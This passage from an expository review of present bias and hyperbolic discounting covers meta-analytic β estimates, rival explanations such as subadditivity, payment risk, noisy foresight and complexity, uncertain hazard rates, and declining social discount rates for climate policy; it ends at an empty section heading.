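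Halevy thinks two features of the design may explain the difference. First, subjects made their advance decisions about work while in the laboratory and their later ones online. Second, the method of deciding which choices counted was one that had influenced subjects in other experiments. When Augenblick and colleagues repeated the study without the second problem, the change in effort was statistically significant only at high interest rates, where putting off a task added a lot to the later workload.

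Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019) found present bias in people's choices about work. Over several weeks, people chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date, and predicted their own future choices. They accepted roughly a tenth fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and they largely failed to predict this difference. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) describes related work from 2018 in which Augenblick found that a delay of only a few hours removed much of the bias. This suggests that value drops sharply just after the present, which is closer to beta-delta discounting than to a hyperbola that declines gradually over weeks.

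Studies of food, which people normally eat when they get it, disagree about present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found strong present bias for both money and food. The two biases were moderately correlated across students. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, recorded 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen and found no inconsistency on average at the level of the meal, but people who declined an offer to commit themselves in advance were present-biased.

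In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically between occasions, which adds to the doubt about time invariance.

### Pooled estimates of present bias

Most studies that combine the results of these experiments estimate β, because economists report it more often than κ. Many of the experiments use *convex time budgets*, in which a subject divides a sum of money or an amount of work between an earlier and a later date. The experimenter varies the dates and the interest rate, then uses the subject's choices to estimate β and δ together with how quickly the value of extra money falls as the amount grows.

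Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. The average was 0.95, where 1 means no present bias. It was 0.98 for money, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, and 0.88 for effort. They also found signs that researchers selectively report results showing present bias. After correction for this, the figure for money stays close to 1. For effort, two correction methods give 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gives 0.99, which would leave almost no bias. Only nine studies of effort contributed to these figures, so the difference between effort and money is less certain than it appears from the uncorrected averages. The published version, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), also concludes that correction weakens the effect of reward type.

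*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covers experiments of every kind, with 81 estimates from 62 papers. Of the estimates for money, 57% showed statistically significant present bias, 36% no significant bias, and 7% extra weight on the future. Present bias was stronger in the general adult population than among university students, so Halevy's sample may understate it. It did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical rewards, which is some reassurance about hypothetical surveys such as Ruggeri's.

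The same economists have since enlarged the collection to 86 studies. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) estimate β for money at 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). The corrected estimate in the 2021 version was 0.87, so the estimated present bias for money has roughly halved. For other rewards, β is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. The economists find the strongest present bias for direct consumption, with effort between consumption and money.

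These averages are hard to interpret if people discount hyperbolically, because the estimate of β then depends on the delays in the experiment. For example, the person in the previous section has a κ of 0.2 per day. If a researcher fitted beta-delta weights to her choices between payments now, in one week and in two weeks, the estimated β would be 0.66. With delays of one and two months, it would be 0.27. Differences in delays alone could explain some of the variation between studies.

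Taken at face value, the estimates imply that reversals over money should be uncommon. A beta-delta discounter plans to wait and then gives in only if the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller lies between 1/δ^τ and 1/(βδ^τ), where τ is the time between them. Over a wait of a day or so, δ^τ is close to 1, so someone with β = 0.938 will reverse only if the later payment is less than about 7% larger. She would plan to wait for $110 instead of $100, and then do so. For rewards other than money, with β = 0.750, the range extends to about 33%. Someone with this average bias could plan to wait an extra day for a 25% larger portion of food, then eat the smaller one when it became available.

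## Competing explanations: interval length, payment risk, noise and complexity

Measured discount rates can fall with delay even if nobody has hyperbolic time preferences. People may respond too little to the length of a wait, doubt that the money will arrive, see distant rewards less clearly, or get the arithmetic wrong. Some of these explanations imply that people will keep to their plans as the dates approach, so a falling rate alone is not enough to predict that they will break them.

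### Interval length

When Thaler moved the later payment from three months to three years, the wait between the two payments also grew. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, proposed that the length of this interval explains the falling rate. He calls discounting *subadditive* when people discount more over a period divided into parts than over the same period undivided.

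Suppose a woman compares two payments by multiplying the later one by 0.8^√L, where L is the number of months between them.

| Months between payments | Weight on the later payment | Implied monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 11.8% |
| 9 | 0.512 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 0.41 | 5.7% |

Discounting one month at a time would give a four-month weight of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, but she applies 0.64 to the four months as a single interval. Her discounting depends only on the gap between two payments, so her choice between them stays the same as they come near. She requires $125 in a month to give up $100 now, and $125 in month 13 to give up $100 in month 12. But an experimenter who always made the earlier payment immediate would see the last column and conclude that she discounts hyperbolically.

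Her preferences form a cycle on a single day, which a hyperbolic discounter's never do. She gives any two-month interval a weight of 0.73. Since 130 × 0.73 is about 95, she prefers $100 now to $130 in two months, and since 170 × 0.73 is about 124, she prefers $130 in two months to $170 in four. But she gives the full four months a weight of 0.64, and 170 × 0.64 is about 109, so she also prefers $170 in four months to $100 now. The money pump for cyclic preferences therefore applies to her directly.

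Read ran three experiments in which subjects chose between payments. All three showed strong subadditivity, and Read found no evidence that impatience declined with delay once he allowed for it. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, instead used matching, in which people name the sum that would make two payments equally good, and again found strong subadditivity. They also found weak evidence of increasing patience, but thought subadditivity alone might explain all their results.

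Interval length is a good explanation for discount rates that fall as the later payment is delayed further, as in Thaler's survey, but it cannot explain preference reversals in experiments that kept the interval fixed and moved both payments. Nearly all of Kirby and Herrnstein's subjects switched under those conditions, and a person who cared only about the interval would not have done so.

### Payment risk and the trouble with money

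A subject can be certain of cash in hand but not of an experimenter's promise to pay later. Suppose she thinks any later payment has a 10% chance of failing, however long the delay. Her discount weights are then 1, 0.9δ, 0.9δ² and so on, which are the beta-delta weights with β = 0.9. With δ close to 1 per day, she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 is worth about $99 to her, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

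Whether she later changes her mind depends on what she is worried about. If she doubts the experimenter's honesty, an offer of real cash on day 30 may reassure her, and she will wait for the $110 as planned. If she expects trouble collecting any payment she does not take on the spot, she may take the $100 after all.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger addressed this problem in two 2012 papers. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, they tried to make the earlier and later payments equally reliable and convenient. For example, each student received a small fixed payment on both dates, so choosing a single date for the rest of the money saved no trouble. On average, the students showed no present bias. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger varied the chance that each payment would arrive. When both payments were uncertain, students divided their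 money roughly as standard theory predicts, but when only one was certain, they favoured it more than the theory predicts. A preference for certainty can therefore be mistaken for present bias.

The two may also work together. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers split thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. Many experiments carry out only one of a subject's choices, drawn at random, so no single choice has a certain consequence. If Reddinger is right, those experiments may understate present bias.

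Even when payment is certain, choices about money can also be a poor measure of impatience, because people can borrow and save it. Suppose someone who can borrow at 2% a month is offered $100 today or $110 in a month. She can choose the $110, borrow $100 to spend today, repay $102 next month and keep $8, so she should wait no matter how impatient she is. A patient neighbour with no credit and rent due tonight should still take the $100. A researcher would learn about their finances from these choices, but very little about their taste for early pleasure. This is why Augenblick and colleagues used tedious work, and other researchers used food, neither of which people can easily bank or borrow.

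But people do not seem to treat offers of money this way. If Thaler's respondents had compared his offers with a bank loan, their answers would not have implied annual rates above 100%. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) cites later work by Andreoni and colleagues that found evidence that people consider each offer in isolation rather than make such comparisons. The paper also lists studies in which choices about money predict savings, schooling and exercise. Such choices evidently measure something related to behavior outside the laboratory, though it may not be time preference.

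### A patient agent that cannot see far ahead

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how an agent with no impatience can make hyperbolic choices. The agent doesn't know exactly how good a future event will be, so it imagines the event to get a noisy but unbiased estimate. It then combines this estimate with its prior belief about what such events are usually worth.

The hyperbola follows in a few steps. Let the prior belief be a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. Let the noise also follow a bell curve, with a variance of n for each period of delay, or nt in all. The best estimate then multiplies what the agent imagined by v/(v + nt), because it should trust a noisy impression less. What the agent imagines is on average equal to the true value u, so its estimate is on average

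u · v/(v + nt) = u/(1 + (n/v)·t).

This is the standard hyperbola with κ = n/v. If v is 1 and n is 0.25, an event ten periods away with a true value of 10 gets an average estimate of 2.86. Estimates of unpleasant events shrink in the same proportion, so the agent also worries too little about a distant bill.

Such an agent can plan to wait for the larger reward and then take the smaller one, but only because it sees both more clearly as they approach. This is not a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the agent's information has improved. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that their agents do not want to commit themselves, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Myopia and Discounting* (Offsetting Behaviour, 2017). Commitment would force the agent to act on its earlier, worse judgement. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that more intelligent people will appear to discount less, because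 they forecast better.

The theory is most plausible for things whose value people have to imagine, such as a holiday or a career. It is less obviously suited to a choice between $100 and $110, where the amounts are stated. Applying it there requires assuming that people are unsure what the money will be worth to them.

### Taking the delay out of the problem

People might also choose between dated payments without applying a discount function. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) found in *Money Earlier or Later?* that simple rules of thumb predicted such choices better than exponential or hyperbolic models. The best rules used both the absolute and percentage differences between the options. A delay of 31 days is only 3% longer than one of 30, whereas the difference between today and tomorrow looks large. Absolute differences could also explain why Halevy's students wanted a larger proportional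 reward for waiting when the sums were small, since 5% of $10 is only 50 cents.

Enke and colleagues suspected that people find it hard to value a delayed payment, and that their answers therefore vary too little with the delay. To test this, they built a problem with the same arithmetic but no delay. In the ordinary version, a subject sees a list of choices between a fixed later payment, such as $50 in 12 months, and an earlier sum that falls by $2 in each row. The row at which she switches shows what the later payment is worth to her. In the *atemporal mirror*, the fixed option becomes "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removes 4%, and the subject immediately receives whatever she chooses.

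The mirror task has a correct answer, $30.64 (50 × 0.96¹²), and a preference for early rewards can't justify a different one. If subjects' answers still follow a hyperbolic curve, they are making mistakes.

Five hundred people did 18 tasks of each kind, in random order. To keep one version from influencing the other, Enke and colleagues compared only the version each person saw first. In both versions, subjects discounted more steeply than an exponential curve over short delays or few shrinkings, and less steeply over long delays or many shrinkings. The annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, for each additional twelve shrinkings. (The regression table gives slightly closer figures, 5.8 and 5.1.) People who undervalued a mirror also tended to undervalue the matching delayed payment, with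 a correlation of 0.34.

A small bias towards the middle of the scale is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose someone values $100 after it has been shrunk several times, and her answer is always a tenth of the way from the correct value towards $50.

| Shrinkings | Correct value | Her answer | Implied loss per 12 shrinkings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96.00 | $91.40 | 66% |
| 12 | $61.27 | $60.14 | 40% |
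| 84 | $3.24 | $7.92 | 30% |

The true loss is 39% throughout. A researcher who interpreted the participant's answers as preferences would report steeply declining impatience. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the actual mirror data, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also estimated a β of 0.85, even though present bias was impossible in that task. Their delay data gave a β of 0.77.

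In a separate experiment, 645 people answered ordinary questions about delayed money and rated how sure they were of each valuation. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their choices. Between delays of about one month and seven years, the implied annual rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people were unsure and by a factor of 2 when they were certain. The link between doubt and declining impatience also held when Enke and colleagues compared the same person's more and less certain answers. Using choices that people made without doubt and repeated consistently, they estimate that mistakes account for at least 90% of declining impatience.

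They also gave 302 further subjects a harder version of the problem. Some saw $40 written as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12, others saw the dates disguised in the same way, and all had 25 seconds to answer. The implied rate fell by 8.8 points a year, compared with 6.9 for plain descriptions. Because these subjects faced both a time limit and awkward notation, haste may explain part of the difference.

Read's subadditivity also appeared in the mirror tasks. Splitting a period in two raised the implied annual rate by 7.6 points for delays and 9.9 points for shrinkings, so people seem to misjudge the number of steps whether or not time is involved. Enke and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that subjects who were certain of their answers showed no subadditivity, because their regression for money still shows a gap of 3.6 points at zero uncertainty.

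Much of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. The experimenters paid real money to a fifth of the subjects for the mirrors, but the delayed sums in the main comparison were hypothetical. This allowed delays of up to seven years and let the experimenters tell people to ignore payment risk. A further 500 subjects chose between real food-delivery vouchers, which were hard to save because each was valid for only a week, and again the uncertain choices were more hyperbolic. The published version (2025) limits its main hypothesis to discount rates "over money". The economists think that complexity may also distort choices about consumption, but they leave this to future experiments.

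### Disputes over mirror tasks

Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) had already used mirrors to study gambling. Subjects valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless mirrors, such as 10% of $25 for certain. They overvalued small percentages and undervalued large ones in both, a pattern psychologists usually attribute to how people feel about risk.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute these results to a confusing design. According to the methods blog Data Colada, 75% of the subjects made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuations of mirrors were correct, but those of lotteries still showed the usual pattern. About 21% of all subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of a prize above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers tend towards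 the middle of the scale, so they can produce the pattern by themselves. They can also produce a correlation between the two tasks, because the same people are careless in both.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that his results hold among the subjects who made no errors when measured by the mean instead of the median. He considers the median a poor summary of their answers.

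This criticism concerns lotteries, but the argument about careless answers also applies to time. Enke and colleagues' lists run from $2 up to the full later payment, so a subject who switches at a random row will undervalue payments after short delays and overvalue payments after long ones, as in the table above. The objection does not refute their conclusion, because carelessness, like bad arithmetic, is not a hyperbolic taste. It does affect how far one can generalise, since mirrors could overstate the errors in ordinary experiments if people find "shrunk 12 times" more confusing than "in 12 months". Separate evidence of error comes from the ordinary delay questions, where 60% of answers changed when the same list came up again, although a shift of one $2 row was enough to count. A choice between just two options would be a better check, since random answers would then split evenly instead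 of producing what looks like a hyperbolic curve. George Wu did this for lotteries and found that people treated lotteries quite differently from mirrors.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can show the same pattern, but argues that preferences about risk are still preferences about risk even if they share a feature with other preferences. He notes that researchers have long seen similar patterns in choices about time. Much of this dispute is about the word "preference". If it means whatever guides a person's choices, complexity helps to explain hyperbolic discounting and does not replace it. But if it means what she would want after working the problem out correctly, a discount curve that results from mistakes can't be used to judge her welfare.

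Offering people advice is one way to find out what they want on reflection. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber report that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This makes more sense if they saw their impatience as a possible mistake.

### Which observations separate the explanations

Complexity does not explain all of Enke and colleagues' results. When they moved both payments back by four or six months and kept the interval fixed, the implied annual rate fell by 4.2 points in the main experiment, 3.1 in the second and 4.1 for vouchers. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised it by 3.8 points. The fall was no larger among uncertain subjects or with harder descriptions. Enke and colleagues regard this small effect as true present bias and advise researchers to estimate β from such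 comparisons, not from the shape of the whole curve.

As Halevy's experiment showed, however, a comparison made on one day cannot establish that anyone will change her mind. It cannot rule out payment risk either, unless the experimenter has dealt with that separately. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

| Explanation | Rate falls when both payments move back | Switches to the sooner reward when asked again | Wants to commit in advance | Pattern appears in mirrors |
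|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic taste or present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she foresees the switch | No |
| Interval length | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Payment risk | Yes | Depends on the risk | No | No |
| Noisy foresight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Complexity | No | No consistent direction | No | Yes |

Mirror tasks are the best test for complexity, and repeated choices are the best test for interval length. Neither test can separate present bias from noisy foresight, since people with either one switch as the rewards approach. Only a wish to commit distinguishes present bias from noisy foresight. Ainslie's pigeons are useful evidence, since a bird that switched only because it saw the rewards more clearly up close would have had no reason to remove the temptation beforehand.

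In people, a demand for commitment is harder to interpret. A present-biased person who expects to keep to her plan will not pay for help, so a lack of demand does not rule out present bias. Demand is not conclusive evidence of it either, because Enke and colleagues cite evidence that noise or confusion can make people appear to want commitment when they do not. The most convincing case would be someone who repeatedly switches towards immediate consumption or away from immediate work, predicts that she will, and pays to prevent it. Augenblick and Rabin's workers switched in this way but largely failed to predict it. Halevy's students, whose choices involved money, changed their minds in both directions, which is closer to what noise or changing finances would produce.

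## Hyperbolic curves from uncertain hazard rates and interest rates

In the earlier example of payment risk, a later payment had a 10% chance of failing however long the delay. Often the risk grows with the delay, because a debtor has more time to go bankrupt. The chance of loss per unit of time is the *hazard rate*. If a person knows the rate and it is constant, a promise loses value exponentially with delay. If she is unsure of the rate, she should average the exponential curves for all the rates she thinks possible, and the resulting curve can be exactly hyperbolic. Economists have applied the same calculation to public projects when the interest rate is unknown.

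### Averaging exponential curves

The earlier mixture of δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5 gave an average curve that only resembled a hyperbola. With the right spread of rates, the average is exactly the standard hyperbola. Let λ (lambda) be the rate in continuous time, so that the exponential weight is e^(−λt). Suppose the possible values of λ have the probability density (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ), an exponential distribution with mean κ, in which low rates are the most likely. The average weight at delay t is

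∫₀^∞ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) · 1/(1/κ + t) = 1/(1+κt).

The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(1/κ + t)), which integrates to 1/(1/κ + t). The generalised hyperbola comes from a gamma distribution with shape α, scale κ and mean ακ, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−λ/κ). Integrating in the same way gives an average weight of (1+κt)^(−α). Setting α = 1 gives the exponential distribution and the standard hyperbola again.

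The average curve flattens because the steep curves soon shrink to almost nothing and leave only the shallow ones. If κ is 0.2 per day, rates above 0.2 start with 37% of the probability but contribute less than 0.1% of the average weight at 30 days.

### Sozou's unknown hazard

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, interpreted λ as a hazard rate. A reward is then worth its size times the probability that it will still be available, and the hyperbola plots this survival probability against delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this interpretation doesn't include a dislike of waiting itself. Omar Azfar later added ordinary exponential impatience to the model, which multiplies the hyperbola by an exponential weight. The discount rate still falls, but towards the person's rate of impatience rather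 than zero.

In Sozou's example, someone prefers wine in three months to cake in two months, but cake now to wine in one month. Suppose κ is 1 per month, so the survival probabilities for zero to three months are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the wine is worth 1.5 cakes, wine in one month has an expected value of 0.75 cakes, compared with 1 for cake now. When both rewards are delayed by two more months, the wine has an expected value of 0.375 cakes and the cake 0.333.

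Some evidence suggests that people discount for risk even when nobody mentions it. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) cites a 1989 study by Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil, which found strong support for the hypothesis that delayed outcomes carry an implicit risk. It also cites a 1956 experiment by Alvin Mahrer, in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenter strengthened their trust in the person promising the reward. Neither result shows that the perceived risk follows 1/(1+κt).

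### Why survival prevents a reversal

The person gives the wine and cake answers on a single day. By the time a reward is due, they have learned more about the hazard rate, because a promise that has lasted a month is less likely to have a high one.

Suppose she has waited s days and the reward is still available. Each possible rate λ had a probability e^(−λs) of letting it last that long, so her updated beliefs are proportional to e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λs). This is again an exponential distribution, now with mean κ/(1+κs). Her discount curve has the same form as before but is less steep. The weight she gives to a reward t days from now is

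1/(1 + κt/(1+κs)) = (1+κs)/(1+κ(s+t)).

The denominator depends only on the calendar date s+t, and the numerator is the same for every reward. The ratio of her weights for any two fixed dates therefore stays constant while she waits.

The table uses the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, with κ = 0.2 per day at the start.

| Day | Updated κ | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
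|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| 29 | 0.029 | 97.1 | 103.9 |
| 30 | 0.0286 | 100 | 106.9 |

The $110 is always worth about 7% more to her than the $100, so she waits for it. If κ had stayed at 0.2, she would have switched to the $100, as before. The switching delay gives the same result. Its last term, 1/κ, grows by one with each day she survives, so the switching delay shrinks by one day. The wait for the $100 also shrinks by one day, so it never falls below the switching delay.

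On day 0, she would have chosen $100 at once over $110 the next day. Her answers are therefore time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant, like those of some of Halevy's students.

Halevy's 2005 paper proves a more general result. If a person updates her beliefs correctly and her pure time preference depends only on delay, she is time consistent exactly when that preference is exponential, however the hazard changes over time. Her overall impatience falls with delay exactly when the hazard she expects falls. This is a problem if the hazard is death, since adult death rates rise with age. Halevy replies that people do not know how frail they are, and that surviving is evidence that they are less frail. In his model, a person's death rate is her frailty multiplied by e^(bt), where b is the speed of ageing. If her prior belief about frailty is exponential with mean κ, the death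 rate she expects falls over time only if b is less than κ.

Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, so b is about 0.09 per year. To meet this condition, she would have to start out expecting a death rate above 9% a year, which is far higher than the real risk for most young adults. A gamma prior with a small α allows a lower average rate, but only by concentrating nearly all the risk in a small minority. The risk that a promise will be broken is a more plausible source of a falling hazard than the risk of death.

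### When uncertainty does produce reversals

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, agree that Sozou's model cannot explain why people put off a tax return when the chosen date arrives. They also claim that the model "predicts just the opposite", because the expected hazard is lower by then and the person should be more patient than before. But when she compared days 30 and 31 on day 0, she already used the lower hazard she would expect if the promise survived to day 30, so her patience about those two dates does not change.

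Sozou's curve can produce a preference reversal if the person does not update their estimate of the hazard rate. Halevy suggests that people may carry a rule of thumb from ordinary life into experiments, and continue to treat a promise as risky even when the experimenter describes it as certain. An artificial agent could fail to update simply because it has no record of how long it has survived. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), the environment draws a new hazard rate at the start of each episode, or run of the task, and keeps it until the episode ends. An agent that acts only on its current position cannot use its survival so far to revise its estimate of that rate.

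A new hazard in the middle of the wait can also cause a reversal, but only if the person did not expect it. Suppose the hazard rate is drawn again from the original distribution on day 30. If this surprises her, she goes back to κ = 0.2 and takes the $100. If she knew about it on day 0, she would have valued the $110 at 110/(7 × 1.2), or $13.10, which is less than the $14.30 for the $100, so she would have planned to take the $100 from the start.

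Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that rewards sometimes arrive early. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, while a flock of crows may come and eat the fruit. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 4, and the blackberries are worth 135 and should ripen on day 12. The crows arrive at a known, constant hazard rate of 0.1 per day, and each bush has a probability of 0.08 of ripening on any particular earlier day. At the start, the blackberries are worth 77 to the bird and the raspberries 72, because the blackberries will very probably ripen early. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are ready and worth 100, while the blackberries have fewer chances left to ripen early and are worth only 91, so the bird switches to the raspberries.

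In that setting the bird is right to switch, because it has learned that the blackberries will not come in the first four days, so it would not want to prevent itself from switching. To explain why pigeons do commit themselves, Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that evolution gave animals urges suited to typical uncertainty. In a laboratory where food always comes on schedule, switching is a mistake, and a bird can learn from experience to block the urge. They note that few pigeons pecked the committing key often in early rounds, and that those that came to use it were mostly birds that had kept switching. This fits the theory well, but hyperbolic preferences combined with gradual learning about what the key does would probably produce much the same behavior, so the pigeon evidence is not enough to tell which account is right.

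### Weitzman's survey of economists

The identity matters most over very long periods. At a discount rate of 4%, a benefit of $1 million in 300 years is worth about $6 today, so the choice of rate can determine whether a climate policy passes a cost-benefit test. Economists disagree about the rate. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked economists what real interest rate they would apply to projects to mitigate climate change. The 2,160 answers had a mean of just under 4% and a standard deviation of just under 3%.

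Weitzman averaged the discount weights implied by the answers, rather than the rates themselves, because the present value of a future benefit is proportional to its weight. A gamma distribution fitted the answers reasonably well. Its mean is ακ and its variance is ακ², so with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, α = (4/3)² ≈ 1.78 and κ = 0.0009/0.04 = 0.0225 per year.

| Years ahead | Discount rate | Average weight | Weight at a flat 4% |
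|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.6% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 0.026 | 0.000006 |

The value of one unit a year for ever is the area under the weight curve, 1/(κ(α−1)), or about 57 years' worth of the flow. At a flat 4% it is 25 years' worth. (The area is finite only because α is greater than 1.)

Every economist in this calculation believes in a constant discount rate, so the decline in the combined rate comes entirely from their disagreement. In the very long run, only the lowest rates matter, which *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes as "a dictatorship of the patient".

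The weight given to the far future therefore depends on the few lowest rates. Suppose half the economists had answered 1% and the other half 7%. The mean and standard deviation would still be 4% and 3%, and a perpetual stream would still be worth about 57 times its annual flow. But the discount rate could never fall below 1%. The average weight would be close to the gamma figure at 300 years, but about 160 times smaller at 1,000 years. Most of the answers Weitzman received were between 1% and 6%, so the shape of his curve over many centuries depends on the part of the distribution where he had the least data.

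The economist Christian Gollier objected that one can also average what a dollar invested today will grow to, in which case the highest rate dominates. If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, averaging present values over 100 years gives an effective rate of 1.7%, whereas averaging future values gives 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman later resolved the conflict by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth in each scenario. Both methods then give a rate that declines towards the lowest possible one.

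It also matters why the economists disagree. If they have different values, averaging their weights is one way to let everyone count. But if each is independently estimating the same true rate, the mean of 2,160 answers with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of only about 0.065 points, and the effective rate would still be 3.99% after 300 years. Economists read the same literature, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the real uncertainty in their forecasts is probably somewhere between those two figures.

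More recent opinions are closer together. Drupp (2015) surveyed 197 experts and found a mean recommended long-term rate of 2.25% and a median of 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Because the spread is narrower, the resulting discount rate declines more slowly, though it also starts lower.

### Interest rates that drift

Uncertainty about future interest rates can produce a falling discount rate even when today's interest rate is known. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, let the interest rate follow a geometric random walk, rising or falling by a random proportion each year. To find the weight on a benefit in year t, they discount it at the yearly rates along each possible path and average the results over all paths. Masoliver (2018) reports that, in some circumstances, this average falls as t^(−1/2) in the far future, which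 matches the tail of a generalised hyperbola with α = 0.5.

The exponent comes from a general property of random walks. A path keeps a substantial weight only if the rate drops close to zero early and stays low, since a long spell at 4% or more reduces the weight to almost nothing. Such a path resembles a series of coin tosses in which heads never takes the lead. The chance of such a series is about 8% over 100 tosses and 0.8% over 10,000, so it falls by a factor of ten when the number of tosses rises by a factor of a hundred, as t^(−1/2) implies.

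Naked Capitalism's *Cash Flow Discounting Leads to “Astronomically” Large Mistakes Over the Long Term* (2011) quantifies the effect for an average rate of 4%. The results are similar to those of ordinary discounting for about the first 100 years, but at 500 years the ordinary weight is too small by a factor of a million.

A person who discounts this way need not be time inconsistent. She applies whatever rate holds each year, and changes a plan only when the rate has moved unpredictably. Farmer and Geanakoplos conclude that hyperbolic discounting can be rational. But the exact power law depends on the rate following a geometric random walk, which can never become negative and has no tendency to return to a normal level.

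Later work by the same economists dropped both features. Geanakoplos and Farmer (2013), in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future*, examined records from 14 countries and found long periods of negative real interest rates in all of them. They therefore used a model in which the rate can go below zero but is always pulled back towards a mean m. If σ measures the size of the random shocks and a the strength of the pull, the discount rate for the far future settles at

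m − σ²/(2a²),

before any allowance for investors' dislike of risk. With m = 3%, σ = 0.01 and a = 0.1, this is 2.5%. Halving the pull to 0.05 lowers it to 1%, because low rates then last longer and have more time to compound. Geanakoplos and Farmer estimated that the long-run rate was positive in nine countries and negative in five.

*Discounting the distant future* (Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues, 2023) added an allowance for risk, which raises the long-run rate, and estimated that rate at 1.7% for the United Kingdom and 2.2% for the United States. In this model the discount rate can fall with delay, but it levels off, so discounting is exponential at very long delays. The case for low long-term rates therefore doesn't require a hyperbolic discount curve.

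### Falling official rates and consistency

Governments can build a declining discount rate into their rules for judging projects. In 2003 the British Treasury's guidance, the Green Book, set a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75, and lower rates after that, down to 1% beyond 300 years.

*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic* points out that a discount rate can vary without creating time inconsistency. Restarting the schedule, however, can create it. Suppose a project will cost £100 million in year 40 and return £138 million in year 50. Under the British schedule, the rate between those years is 3%, so the required return is £134 million and the project passes. If officials restart the schedule in year 40, the rate for the next ten years is 3.5%, the required return rises to £141 million, and the project fails. If they instead tie the 3% rate to calendar years, the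 project still passes.

Restarting the schedule is reasonable when it declines because future interest rates are uncertain, as long as officials update it with what they have learned. A rejection in year 40 then follows from new information. Disagreement about values is harder to deal with, because 40 years passing is not evidence against anyone's discount rate the way survival is evidence against a high hazard rate. Halevy, following Azfar, notes that Weitzman's framework leads to time-inconsistent choices for this reason. A government could avoid them by reducing the impatient economists' influence each year, as if survival were evidence against their rates, but those economists would have little reason to agree.

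Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, cite proofs that no rule of this averaging kind can combine exponential discounters with different rates and remain time consistent. They show that the geometric mean of the weights satisfies a form of time consistency and some other standard requirements. For δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.67^t, which is also exponential. A government that combined its economists' opinions this way would keep to its plans, but its discount rate would be constant instead of falling over time.

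## The beta-delta model in economics

Most economists who study saving and self-control use the beta-delta weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, rather than the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+κt). The beta-delta weights are easier to calculate with and, unlike the hyperbolic weights, have a finite sum. But economists who use them must decide how long the present lasts and which of a person's conflicting preferences to count when judging a policy.

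### From generations to one life

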